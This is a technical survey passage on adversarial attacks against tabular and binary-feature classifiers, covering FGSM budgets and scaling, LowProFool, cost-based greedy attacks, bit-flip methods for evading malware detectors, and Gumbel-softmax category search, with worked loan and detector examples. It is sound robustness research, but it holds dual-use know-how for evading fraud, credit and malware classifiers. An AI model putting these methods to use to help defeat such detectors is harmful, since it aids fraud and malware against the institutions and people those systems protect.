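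The most recent large test supports the link between input dimension and vulnerability but does not establish its cause. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on photographs of seeds and food, and on AI-generated pictures, shrunk to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. The average squared change per pixel that an attacker needs to succeed on 90% of images fell as the resolution rose. For one seed classifier, it was about ten times smaller at 400 pixels than at 64.

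Several theories attribute this to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and assume that the images of a class are spread widely. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found instead that the volume a class occupies shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew, in which case the best-known theoretical bound predicts nothing.

None of these experiments used tables, and they would be hard to repeat there because a credit request can't be enlarged from 28 columns to 784 and keep its meaning. The arithmetic for linear models does carry over safely. The strength of the attack is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, but that sum should include only the columns the attacker can change, which may be far fewer than n.

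### The loan row in its own units

Converting the signed step at ε = 0.1 back from scaled values shows what it asks of the applicant.

| Column | Before | After the step | Nearest whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 40 | 47.2 | 47 |
| Income | 50,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Past defaults | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

The step changes age by 7.2 years, doubles income, and reduces the number of defaults from 1 to 0.6. Rounding age to 47 and defaults back to 1, while leaving the other inputs as the step set them, lowers the approval probability from 0.644 to 0.572. Nearly all of this drop comes from the default count, because rounding cancels the 0.3 that its 0.1 step had added to the score.

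Removing the default alone would have given an approval probability of 0.599 and a valid row. That probability is higher than the one the full attack gives after rounding. The gradient correctly pointed towards fewer defaults, but the step was too short to reach the next whole number.

Rounding changes an attacked image much less, because saving it as an 8-bit file moves each pixel by at most half a level, or about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the defaults column, half a level is 0.125, which exceeds the entire budget. Rounding to the nearest whole number undoes the change to defaults for any ε below 0.125, while the rounded age changes by a year once ε passes 0.007.

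Rounding in the direction of the step instead takes 0.6 defaults down to 0 and keeps the attacker's gain, but it moves the column by 0.25, two and a half times the budget. The defaults column has no valid change at ε = 0.1, so treating one default as a small change requires giving that column a larger budget than the others.

### How scaling sets the step

The meaning of ε depends on how the columns are scaled. Under min–max scaling, ε is a share of the column's range. Standardising, the other common method, subtracts the column's average and divides by its standard deviation, so ε is a number of standard deviations. Without scaling, ε is in the column's own units, such as years, currency units or number of defaults.

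Suppose the standard deviations in the invented table are 12 years for age, 30,000 for income and 0.5 for past defaults. A budget of 0.1 then raises income by 50,000 under min–max scaling, by 3,000 after standardising, and by 0.1 currency units without scaling.

Rewriting the loan model for a different scaling doesn't change its predictions. The table gives the smallest ε at which a signed step on only the three numerical columns reverses the rejection, and the changes that step makes to those columns.

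| Scaling | Smallest ε | Age | Income | Past defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max | 0.046 | +3.3 years | +23,100 | −0.19 |
| Standardised | 0.497 | +6.0 years | +14,900 | −0.25 |
| Raw units | 0.459 | +0.5 years | +0.46 | −0.46 |

Every row has the same model, applicant and outcome, but the attacks are quite different. In raw units, the attack works almost entirely by subtracting about half a default, because 46 cents of extra income has almost no effect. A reported ε therefore means little without the scaling, and two studies using ε = 0.1 may have allowed very different changes.

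Min–max scaling works poorly on skewed columns, where most values are close together and a few are far away. Suppose most applicants in the invented table earn between 20,000 and 100,000, and only a few earn close to the maximum of 500,000. A budget of 0.1 lets income change by 50,000, which is more than half the width of the band that contains most applicants. Adding one applicant who earns 5,000,000 would make the range ten times as wide, and the same budget would then let everyone's income change by 500,000.

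Standardising reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In a table of 1,000 rows with an average income of 60,000, replacing an ordinary applicant with the newcomer raises the standard deviation from 30,000 to about 159,000. Taking the logarithm of income first often works better, because a fixed step then changes income by a fixed percentage. A step of 0.1 in the natural logarithm raises an income of 50,000 to about 55,300 and one of 500,000 to about 553,000.

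Skew may also make the model easier to attack. Most incomes in the example fall between 0.04 and 0.2 after scaling, so the model needs a large weight on income to tell these applicants apart. Changing income by ε then shifts the model's score by ε times that weight. This resembles Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, although they worked with images.

Some evidence suggests that FGSM handles columns with narrow distributions badly. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) compares five attacks on three kinds of model and five datasets. FGSM, PGD and the tabular attack LowProFool tended to change these columns more than DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's method did, both of which look for the smallest successful change. FGSM cannot avoid this because the sign function discards all information about how much a column normally varies.

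### A separate limit for each column

The derivation of FGSM needs only a small adjustment to allow for unequal columns. Let Rᵢ be the permitted scale of feature i, and require each change δᵢ to lie between −εRᵢ and εRᵢ. Each limit still applies to one feature alone, so the attacker again moves every feature to the end of its interval:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + ε·Rᵢ·sign(gᵢ)

The estimated rise in loss is ε(R₁|g₁| + R₂|g₂| + … + Rₙ|gₙ|). Setting every Rᵢ to 1 gives the original method, and setting any Rᵢ to 0 leaves column i unchanged.

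Dividing each feature by its Rᵢ and running plain FGSM on the result gives the same attack. The gradient with respect to the divided feature is Rᵢgᵢ, which has the same sign as gᵢ, and converting back multiplies the step by Rᵢ. Every choice of scaling therefore sets the limits, even if unintentionally. In the original units, min–max scaling sets Rᵢ to the feature's range, standardising sets it to the standard deviation, and leaving the data unscaled sets it to 1.

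The attack on the loan row is more sensible if each limit reflects how much the applicant could change that feature. Suppose the applicant cannot change their age, could plausibly overstate income by 10,000, and could get one default removed from the record. With ε = 1 and these amounts as the Rᵢ, the step leaves age at 40, raises income to 60,000 and lowers defaults to 0, so no value needs rounding. The income change adds 0.08 to the score and the removed default adds 0.75, which raises the approval probability to 0.618.

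The limits can also differ by direction. An applicant may find it easy to overstate income and pointless to understate it, so the upward limit can be 10,000 and the downward limit 0. The attacker then uses the limit for the direction the gradient points in.

Someone still has to supply the Rᵢ, and researchers have tried several sources for them.

### Avoiding the columns that an examiner checks

Ballet and colleagues consider a bank customer who enters false information to get a loan and hopes that no expert will notice. They assume that an expert pays most attention to the columns that matter most for the decision, such as income. Their attack, LowProFool, tries to change minor columns instead. In their illustration, the customer alters the number of pets rather than the salary.

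Each feature gets an importance vᵢ, equal to the absolute value of its correlation with the class label, rescaled so that the importances together form a vector of length 1. The perceptibility of a change r is the Euclidean length of the list v₁r₁, v₂r₂ and so on. The attack then looks for a change that minimises

loss for the wanted class + λ × perceptibility

where λ sets how strongly to punish changes to important columns. It takes many small steps down the gradient of this sum, clips each feature to the range that occurs in the data, and returns the least perceptible row that changed the prediction.

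On a linear model, the least perceptible successful change alters feature i in proportion to wᵢ/vᵢ², so a column changes more if the model relies on it and the examiner pays it little attention. Suppose that, before rescaling, the loan row's importances are 0.1 for age and 0.5 each for income and past defaults. Rescaling multiplies them all by the same number, so it does not affect the result. Without weighting, the shortest change that reaches the decision boundary raises age by half a year and income by 27,500, and lowers past defaults by 0.17. With weighting, it raises age, the column the examiner is least expected to check, by 10 years and income by 22,200, and lowers past defaults by 0.13.

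Ballet and colleagues compared LowProFool with DeepFool and FGSM on neural networks trained on four credit datasets. They dropped columns with unordered categories and treated whole-number columns as continuous. They measured success as the share of 250 test rows whose predicted class changed, and averaged perceptibility over those successful rows.

| Dataset | LowProFool success | DeepFool success | FGSM success | LowProFool perceptibility | DeepFool perceptibility |
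|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94.0% | 100% | 19.2% | 0.039 | 0.076 |
| Default Credit Card | 85.6% | 99.6% | 58.8% | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Australian Credit | 96.8% | 100% | 0% | 0.210 | 0.263 |
| Lending Club | 94.4% | 99.6% | 0% | 0.014 | 0.024 |

LowProFool's changes were less perceptible than DeepFool's in every case, but its success rate was slightly lower. Measured without the weights, its changes were 1.7 times as large on average. These results are expected, because the perceptibility measure is the quantity that LowProFool minimises and DeepFool ignores. The experiment doesn't test whether a loan officer would miss the changes. The researchers chose correlation as a simple stand-in for expert judgement and say that other definitions are possible.

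The researchers conclude from the FGSM success rates that the method reaches its limits on tabular data, but the two success rates of zero are somewhat suspect. On Lending Club, DeepFool changed nearly every prediction with perturbations that averaged only 0.107 in Euclidean norm. If the network is roughly linear over such a short distance, a signed step with ε = 0.107 should also cross the boundary unless clipping prevents it, because the distance to a flat boundary is never greater in the max norm than in the Euclidean norm. The researchers do not report which ε they used for FGSM, so the failure may come from that setting rather than the method.

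### Giving important columns more room

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, use importance in the opposite way, letting more important features move further. These changes don't have to go unnoticed by a person. The aim is to train models that withstand realistic attacks, so the training examples make larger changes to the features that an attacker would benefit most from changing.

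One approach replaces the usual limit ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, where Ω is a matrix. If Ω is diagonal, feature i can change by at most ε/Ωᵢᵢ, so 1/Ωᵢᵢ takes the place of Rᵢ. A first version makes Ωᵢᵢ inversely proportional to the feature's correlation with the label, which lets strongly correlated features change more. Another uses Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction among its features by how much each contributed. A third blocks changes to features the attacker cannot alter.

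A matrix with entries off the diagonal can also take account of correlations between features. The researchers use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change as

√(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the features vary separately and together. If the features are uncorrelated, this is just the Euclidean length after dividing each change by the feature's standard deviation, so it amounts to standardising. If two features usually rise together, raising both costs less than raising one and lowering the other.

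Erdemir and colleagues matched the average Euclidean size of the changes made in training to keep the comparison fair, then measured how often the trained models caught attacked examples. When a program attacked PDF malware by editing the files themselves, the detection rate was 11.1% without adversarial training, 87.4% after training with uniform limits, and 92.9% after training with Mahalanobis limits based on harmless files. The two adversarially trained models had almost the same accuracy on unaltered files, at 97.6% and 97.8%.

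The difference was larger for a detector of Twitter spammers, even under plain FGSM, which uses uniform limits. With training changes of average size 1 and an attack at ε = 0.5, the model trained with uniform limits caught 40.2% of the attacked spammers, while the model trained with Mahalanobis limits caught 81.3%. With training changes of average size 0.1, the figures were 24.1% and 28.7%, so the advantage depends a lot on the size of the training changes.

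Importance weights based on correlation had mixed results. On German Credit, the researchers used 155 examples made by LowProFool, which also relies on correlations, and expected the model trained with correlation weights to do best. All the non-uniform limits beat the uniform one, but the correlation weights were the best of them at only two training sizes. The disagreement with Ballet and colleagues over which columns should move more is therefore about the attacker's situation. Changing the important columns is risky if a person reviews the rows, but those are the columns to change if only the model processes the rows.

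### A budget in money

Kireev and colleagues limit the attacker by cost instead of similarity. They add up the cost of every altered feature, and the total must stay within a fixed budget. Unlike a norm, a cost can differ for raising and lowering a value, and it works equally well for a change of phone. An altered application counts as an attack if the attacker can carry it out within budget and it gets the wanted decision, even if the true class changes.

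Giving all features a shared budget changes the best attack considerably, because a change to income leaves less of the budget for other features. If each unit of change in feature i uses cᵢ of the budget, the best attack on a linear model works like the ℓ1 step, except that it starts with the feature that has the largest |gᵢ|/cᵢ instead of the largest |gᵢ|.

In their test on a dataset of about 600,000 payments, the researchers priced a new device type at $0.10, a new email domain at $0.20 and a different type of payment card at $20, roughly the price of a card on US darknet markets. For home loans, they assumed an applicant could change 28 of the 33 features. A third dataset held Twitter accounts, and an attacker can buy older accounts, likes and retweets.

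Their attack needs no gradient. It treats every feasible row as a point and connects two points if they differ in one feature. Starting from the real row, it repeatedly checks every neighbour within budget and moves to the one with the largest gain in the model's output per dollar, until the prediction changes. Continuous columns are limited to a grid of values.

On the loan row, suppose faking each 10,000 of extra income costs $50 and clearing the default costs $300. Clearing the default raises the approval probability by 0.185, or 0.0006 per dollar, while the best income change raises it by only about 0.0004 per dollar. The search therefore clears the default and gets the loan for $300. Faking 50,000 of extra income would have been enough, for $250, so the search is not guaranteed to find the cheapest attack.

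In practice, the attack usually cost about as much as the cheapest successful row found by exhaustive search. The median attack matched that minimum, the average attack cost 1.8 times as much, and a few cost more than 100 times as much. Averaged over logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees and TabNet (a neural network for tables), the attack succeeded on 45% of correctly classified payments with a budget of $10, 57% with $30, and 68% with no limit.

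The researchers adapted PGD to their cost model by limiting the weighted total of changes across columns and rounding categories to real ones. They ran it for 100 and 1,000 steps against TabNet, the only one of the three models they could attack this way. The greedy search succeeded more often and at lower cost. This suggests that accounting for unequal costs is not enough for a gradient attack to match the greedy search, and that searching among valid rows is worth the extra runs of the model. But this is only one comparison, and the researchers built the PGD version themselves because no existing attack fitted their cost model.

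Attackers who want a profit also consider what a success is worth. Kireev and colleagues subtract the cost of an attack from its gain, which for payments is the transaction amount. The average profit on the payment data was between about $10 and $125, depending on the model. On home loans it was $400,000 to $600,000, but that counts the entire credit amount as gain, which overstates the benefit to anyone who intends to repay.

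All of these figures depend on invented or estimated prices. The researchers consider this a serious limitation for defenders, who have to guess the attacker's costs, budget and expected gain. A defender can use a lower bound on the costs, since a model that withstands an attacker with low costs should also withstand one with higher costs. Choosing ε for a table requires a similar judgement about every column, but the judgement is easy to miss because ε is a single number.

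## Binary and categorical features

A separate limit for each column handles features that differ in scale, but it does not help with a column that holds only 0 or 1, where a step of 0.1 makes no sense on any scale. Four of the loan row's seven inputs are such columns, one for mortgage and three for employment.

### The plain step on a 0 or a 1

FGSM moves each binary or one-hot input up or down by ε. Clipping to the interval from 0 to 1 cancels a move down from 0 or up from 1. The other two moves produce values between 0 and 1, which have no meaning for these features. With ε = 0.1, a 0 either stays at 0 or becomes 0.1, and a 1 either stays at 1 or becomes 0.9.

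| Value | Direction | After the step | After clipping | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | Down | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Up | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Down | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

A binary feature such as self-employment must be 0 or 1, so the attacker has to convert perturbed values such as 0.1 and 0.9 back to valid ones. Rounding at 0.5 does this, but it also undoes any single step with ε below 0.5. With ε above 0.5, every bit whose gradient points toward the opposite value flips. No value of ε flips only the most useful bits, because the sign function gives large and small gradients the same step size.

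When a fast gradient sign step is rounded back to binary values, it can change a huge number of features or none, which matters most for very wide tables. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) attacked Android malware detectors that read 545,333 binary features, each recording whether an app has some property, such as permission to use the camera. The average malicious app has 62 of them. If the loss had a positive slope for half of the features, one step with ε above 0.5 would add more than 270,000 features to such an app, and a smaller step would add none.

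Rounding the age and default count left the attacked loan row with an approval probability of 0.572. The row still had 1.1 for mortgage, 1.1 for salaried, 0.1 for self-employed and −0.1 for unemployed. Resetting these to 1, 1, 0 and 0 lowers the score by 0.19 and the probability to 0.525. The row is now valid and the model still approves it, but almost all of the remaining gain comes from doubling the income, which adds 0.4 to the score. The seven extra years of age add 0.05.

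Rounding each column separately can still leave a one-hot group with no 1s or with several. Silva and colleagues repair such a group by setting the highest entry to 1 and the rest to 0. After one signed step, the original category's entry is at least 1 − ε and the others are at most ε, so this repair restores the original category unless ε exceeds 0.5.

Even with a larger ε, the perturbed entries give the repair little information for choosing a category. For an applicant like the one in the loan row but unemployed, ε = 0.6 changes the entries to 0.6 for salaried, 0.6 for self-employed and 0.4 for unemployed. The top two are tied, although being salaried adds 0.5 more to the score than being self-employed.

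Skipping the repair can make an attack look much stronger than it is. Silva and colleagues ran HopSkipJump, an image attack that only queries the model, against a tree-based classifier, using 1,000 network connections. Without repair, the attack changed 81.8% of the predictions, but the one-hot columns for connection state held values as high as 247,739. With repair and rounding, it changed 42.9%.

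### Measuring a change of category

The max norm cannot usefully measure changes to binary features, because flipping one bit and flipping a hundred are both changes of size 1. Any ε below 1 rules out every valid flip, while ε = 1 permits all of them, along with any change to the numerical columns. Grosse and colleagues instead limit the number of altered features, as do Podschwadt and Takabi (2019) in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*.

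Measured by Euclidean length, swapping one category for another is always the same large change, as He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) point out in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*. One entry falls from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1, which gives a length of √2, or about 1.41. Doubling the loan row's income has a length of only 0.1. A Euclidean budget therefore either rules out category changes or allows absurd changes to the numerical columns. Silva and colleagues avoid this by combining a Euclidean distance for the scaled numerical columns with a count of the one-hot entries that differ, so a swap counts as 2.

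The encoding may also affect an attack. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a comparison of attacks on tabular data, used one-hot columns and found that they strongly influenced how many features the attacks changed. It suggests that the extra columns spread the change too thinly.

### Estimating the gain from a flip

The sizes of the slopes, which FGSM discards, help to choose flips. Flipping bit j changes it by +1 if it is 0 and by −1 if it is 1, and the expression 1 − 2xⱼ gives the right number in both cases. The straight-line estimate of the rise in loss is therefore

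(1 − 2xⱼ)·gⱼ

Changing category a to category b lowers one entry by 1 and raises another by 1, so the estimated rise is

g_b − g_a

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) derived the swap formula for text, where each position holds one character from an alphabet. One forward and one backward pass give the estimates for every possible swap, while calculating the exact losses would take a separate run of the model for each. This saves a lot of computation for tables with many categories. In *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) attacked a classifier of intrusion-prevention records with 20 columns and 1,103 possible categories in each, so each record has 22,040 possible single swaps.

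For the loan row, the slopes are 0.124 for the mortgage, 0.248 for salaried, 0.041 for self-employed and −0.373 for unemployed.

| Change | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss | New approval probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage: yes to no | −0.124 | −0.114 | 0.344 |
| Salaried to self-employed | −0.207 | −0.178 | 0.300 |
| Salaried to unemployed | −0.621 | −0.388 | 0.136 |

Every change lowers the loss, so none helps the applicant, who already has the most favourable value in both columns. The plain step raised the loss through these columns only by giving them values that no real applicant can have, such as 1.1 for the mortgage and −0.1 for unemployed.

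The estimates rank the three changes correctly, but because the loss curves, the one for unemployment is 60% too large.

### When the estimate fails

A flip goes all the way to the other end of the interval, and in a neural network the slope can change on the way. Suppose a bit x contributes

2x − 5·max(0, x − 0.2)

to the score that the attacker wants to raise. At x = 0 the slope is 2, so the estimated gain from a flip is 2. A move to 0.1 does gain 0.2. Beyond 0.2 the slope is −3, and at x = 1 the contribution is −2. The flip therefore does as much harm as the estimate promised good. Training does little to prevent this. The training rows contain only 0s and 1s in such a column, so the data do not determine how the network behaves in between.

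Grosse and colleagues acknowledge the same risk. They would prefer a change small enough that the gradient stays the same, as is possible with pixels, but a binary feature can only change by 1.

The effect of one flip can also depend on another. A detector might give an app a lower risk score if it has either of two harmless properties, but having both might not lower the score any further. The gradient at the original row is equally steep for both properties, but an attacker who makes both flips gains nothing from the second.

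The usual remedy is to make one flip at a time and recompute the gradient. Grosse and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Compute the slope of the "harmless" output with respect to every feature.
2. Among the features that are 0 and that the attacker may add, find the one with the steepest upward slope.
3. Stop and report failure if that slope is not positive.
4. Otherwise set the feature to 1, and return to the beginning unless the detector now gives the wrong answer or the app has reached the limit on changes.

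They allowed at most 20 additions, each made by adding a line to the app's manifest, the file that declares its components and permissions. This fooled their detectors on roughly 60% to 80% of malicious apps, depending on the network, so the estimates were often good enough even though each addition changed a feature all the way from 0 to 1.

Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search, which keeps several promising sets of changes at each stage, to change up to 10% of the characters in a news article. For more than 90% of articles, the search produced a version that the classifier got wrong with a confidence of at least 0.9. A greedy search, which keeps only the best set, did worse.

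Xu and colleagues measured the error in relying on the gradient more directly, by comparing attacks that could change one feature of each input. One attack chose the feature by trying changes and checking the real loss, and another chose it by the size of the gradient.

| Data | Success, chosen by real loss | Success, chosen by gradient | Time, real loss | Time, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion-prevention records | 66.1% | 41.5% | 38.5 s | 2.06 s |
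| News articles | 41.2% | 32.4% | 15.3 s | 0.35 s |
| Gene sequences | 72.1% | 61.7% | 0.91 s | 0.03 s |

The gradient method was about 19 to 44 times faster, but it missed many successful changes. The shortfall was largest on the intrusion records, which are the closest of the three datasets to an ordinary table.

### Four methods for binary features

*Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts repeated FGSM to attack a detector of Windows malware. The detector's input is 22,761 bits, each showing whether a program uses a particular operating system function. An attacker can usually add a call to a function without harming the program, but removing one may break it. The adapted attacks are therefore allowed only to change 0s to 1s.

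Under this rule, a program whose vector has n₀ zeros has 2^n₀ permitted versions, including the original. The vector (1, 0, 0) has four: (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). All four methods enforce the rule by combining the new vector with the original through a logical OR, which returns 1 wherever either vector has a 1.

The example here is an invented detector with five features and the score

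z = 0.5x₁ − 3x₂ − 2x₃ − x₄ + x₅ + 5

where a positive score means "malicious". A malicious program has the vector 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, a score of 5.5 and a malicious probability of 0.996. The loss slopes are proportional to −0.5, 3, 2, 1 and −1. The attacker would like to remove the first feature, which the rule forbids, and to add the second, third and fourth.

**Repeated FGSM with fixed rounding (dFGSM)** takes k signed steps of size ε through the continuous space, clipping to the range from 0 to 1 after each, and rounds only at the end. A bit becomes 1 if its final value exceeds a threshold α or if it was 1 originally. The method then keeps either the rounded result or the original, whichever has the higher loss.

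Al-Dujaili and colleagues used 50 steps of 0.02, which are small enough to follow a changing gradient and together can move a bit from 0 to 1. On the example the values end at 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. Rounding with α = 0.5 leaves them unchanged, and the OR restores the first bit, giving 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. The score is −0.5, so the program passes as harmless. A bit that starts at 0 needs at least 26 upward steps to pass the threshold, so an attack that stopped after 15 steps would change no bits.

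**Repeated FGSM with random rounding (rFGSM).** The steps are the same, but each bit gets its own rounding threshold, drawn at random between 0 and 1. A bit that ends at 0.3 becomes 1 with a probability of 30%. After 50 steps on the example, all values are 0 or 1, so the result is the same as with fixed rounding. After 15 steps, the values are 0.7, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0. Random rounding then adds at least one feature 66% of the time, and all three, which the attack needs here, 2.7% of the time. On a neural network, slopes can change sign between steps and leave some bits between 0 and 1 even after 50 steps. Random rounding can produce different combinations of these bits, while fixed rounding always gives the same one.

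**Bit gradient ascent (BGA).** This moves directly from one valid vector to another. At each step it flips every bit for which

(1 − 2xⱼ)·gⱼ ≥ ‖g‖₂ / √m

where m is the number of features. The right-hand side is the root mean square of the slopes, so a bit has to contribute at least an average share of the gradient's length. In the example the threshold is proportional to 1.75. The second and third features, at 3 and 2, pass it, and the vector becomes 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 with a score of 0.5. The fourth feature, at 1, never passes, because the slopes of a linear score keep the same proportions. The detector still reports the program as malicious, with a probability of 0.622, although one more addition would have been enough.

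**Bit coordinate ascent (BCA)** flips only the bit with the largest (1 − 2xⱼ)·gⱼ at each step, then recomputes the gradient. On the example, it adds the second, third and fourth features in that order, reaching 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 after three steps, which the classifier labels harmless. With k steps it can add at most k features. Both bit methods return the highest-loss vector they visited.

Bit coordinate ascent can get stuck if a program follows its definition literally. When the largest gain comes from removing one of the original features, the OR cancels the removal, the vector stays the same, and the next step picks the same bit again. In the example, a weight of 4 on the first feature instead of 0.5 would block the attack completely. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes both bit methods as flipping only 0s to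 1s, which avoids the problem, and Grosse and colleagues search only among the 0s.

Li and colleagues also show that PGD with an ℓ1 limit moves only the feature with the steepest gradient at each step, which amounts to bit coordinate ascent when only additions are allowed. Their own PGD versions also allow removals, and they keep the change continuous until the last step, then round each feature to its nearest permitted value.

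Whether removal is realistic depends on the attacker. Podschwadt and Takabi report the argument that a malware author can program the same behaviour another way, but they consider this far harder than adding a feature. They also tested all four methods on Android apps and got very different results from the original 2018 tests, in which bit gradient ascent evaded an undefended detector almost every time. In their tests, it did not increase evasion.

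In their current form, none of the four methods can change a one-hot category. Changing a category to "self-employed", for example, means adding one entry and removing another, but the add-only rule forbids removal. An attacker can instead use the swap formula to choose the best category in one column at a time.

### Categories stored as vectors

Many neural networks for tabular data do not take one-hot columns as input. Instead, they learn a short list of numbers, called an embedding, for each category and store it in a lookup table. The category is only an index into this table, and it has no gradient because there are no entries between one index and the next. The embedding does have a gradient, because it consists of ordinary numbers that feed into the rest of the network.

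One workaround runs FGSM on the embedding. With z for the embedding, the step is

z* = z + ε·sign(∇_z J)

as *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024) writes it for text. The result almost never equals a stored embedding, so the attacker replaces it with the nearest one. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), an evaluation of attacks on text classifiers, credits Gong and colleagues (2018) with this combination of a gradient step and a nearest-neighbour search.

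Suppose a fraud detector represents each type of device as an embedding of two numbers, and a fraudulent payment comes from a phone. The phone's embedding is (0.8, 0.2), and the loss gradient there is (−0.1, 0.4). With ε = 0.2, the signed step moves the embedding to (0.6, 0.4).

| Device | Embedding | Distance from (0.6, 0.4) | Estimated rise in loss after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.28 | 0 |
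| Tablet | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Laptop | (−0.7, 0.9) | 1.39 | 0.43 |

The nearest embedding is the tablet's, so the attacker switches to a tablet. For ε below about 0.18, the phone's embedding would still be nearest and the category would not change, which is another form of the rounding problem.

The last column uses the swap formula, which works for embeddings too. Looking up an embedding gives the same result as multiplying a one-hot vector by the table of embeddings, as *SemAttack* (2022) describes it. The slope for category c is therefore the product of its embedding and the gradient, and the estimated rise from a swap is

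(e_b − e_a) · ∇_z J

where e_a and e_b are the embeddings of the old and new categories. By this estimate the laptop is the best choice, but the nearest-neighbour method would pick it only if ε were above about 0.83. That method favours categories that happen to lie close to the current one. The swap formula compares all of them, although its estimate for a distant category like the laptop is also the least reliable.

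*Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) criticises the nearest-neighbour method for treating all words as equally vulnerable and replacing each with its neighbour, which produces nonsense. Changing every categorical column in a table at once would cause the same problem. *SemAttack* restricts the choice to a set of acceptable replacements, and repeatedly moves the embedding and substitutes the closest permitted word.

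Training a model on small changes to embeddings also protects it less against attack than training it on real changes of category. Ebrahimi and colleagues' attack succeeded on 98.2% of articles against an ordinary text classifier, 87.4% after training with noise added to the embeddings, and 69.3% after training on real character flips.

He and colleagues embed the whole row. They train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a row into a short list of numbers and rebuild the row from that list. The attack changes the compressed list, and the decoder turns it back into a row, picking the most probable category for each categorical column, so every category in the result is a real one. The method optimises the change over many steps rather than taking one signed step, and its results are limited by how well the decoder reconstructs rows. He and colleagues wanted rows that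 resemble the original data, and they show that plain FGSM moves rows from Adult, a dataset of census records, visibly away from the others.

Two other papers also turn the whole table into continuous numbers. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (2020) learns a transformation meant to preserve the structure of the data, so that gradient attacks produce fewer illegal rows. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) converts categories to decimal numbers so that one gradient-based change can cover every column, but it is a backdoor attack, which tampers with the training data.

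### Searching over category probabilities

Another approach assigns a probability to each category in a categorical column and adjusts the probabilities instead of the category. Probabilities remain meaningful after small changes. For example, employment probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 mean that a row drawn at random will be salaried 70% of the time, self-employed 20% and unemployed 10%. The attacker looks for probabilities that give the drawn rows a high average loss.

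Drawing a category is a jump, so it blocks the gradient. Xu and colleagues replace it with a smooth imitation called Gumbel-softmax. For a category j with probability πⱼ, the imitation draw is

xⱼ = exp((log πⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ) / Σ exp((log πᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ)

where the sum runs over all categories, each G is a random number from a fixed distribution, and the temperature τ controls how close the result comes to a real one-hot vector. Suppose the random numbers for the employment list are 0.1, 1.6 and −0.3. With τ = 0.5 the formula gives 0.38, 0.62 and 0.00, and with τ = 0.1 it gives 0.08, 0.92 and 0.00. Both lean towards self-employed, which is the category that a real draw with these random numbers would pick. Because the formula is smooth, backpropagation can carry the slope of the loss back to the probabilities.

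To keep the search from changing every column, Xu and colleagues add up −log π of the original category over all columns and penalise the total once it passes a threshold. The employment list adds 0.36, and a column that is certain to stay the same adds nothing. After the search, they draw 100 discrete rows from the final probabilities and count the attack as successful if any row fools the model without exceeding the limit on changed columns. They repeat this for several thresholds.

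On the intrusion-prevention records, the method was compared with searches that first pick the most influential columns and then look for the best changes to them. The exhaustive searches try every combination, and the greedy ones build a combination step by step.

| Method | Success, 1 column | Success, 2 columns | Success, 5 columns | Time, 2 columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columns by real loss, exhaustive | 66.1% | 81.2% | Over 10 hours | 2,028 s |
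| Columns by gradient, exhaustive | 41.5% | 75.5% | Over 10 hours | 1,022 s |
| Columns by real loss, greedy | 66.1% | 71.3% | 91.2% | 38.1 s |
| Columns by gradient, greedy | 41.5% | 63.7% | 82.4% | 2.0 s |
| Probability search | 67.6% | 80.5% | 96.6% | 13.8 s |

The probability search came close to the exhaustive search at two columns in less than a hundredth of the time, and its running time barely grew with the number of columns. It is slower than the greedy gradient method. On the gene sequences, which have only five categories per position, the exhaustive search was about as successful and was faster for up to three changes. The probability search's advantage over the exhaustive search is therefore greatest when columns have many categories.

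Researchers have since used the same technique on mixed tables, mostly to produce counterfactual explanations, which tell a refused applicant what change would have led to an approval. The calculation resembles an attack but serves a different purpose. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) uses Gumbel-softmax because gradients cannot pass back to one-hot vectors and trying all combinations is infeasible. *ElliCE* (2026) updates the numerical columns directly, along with the category probabilities. During the search it repeatedly holds the numerical values fixed and draws real categories, stopping as soon as one of the resulting rows meets its conditions. This avoids rounding only at the end, when a continuous solution may no longer work. One of the attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues review relaxes one-hot columns in a similar way and penalizes both the number of edits and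 broken correlations between features.

That last penalty addresses rows whose values are each valid but contradict each other. Xu and colleagues draw each column independently, so the draw can produce a loan row that combines "unemployed" with a salary that only an employer could pay.

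## Relations between features and changes that can be carried out

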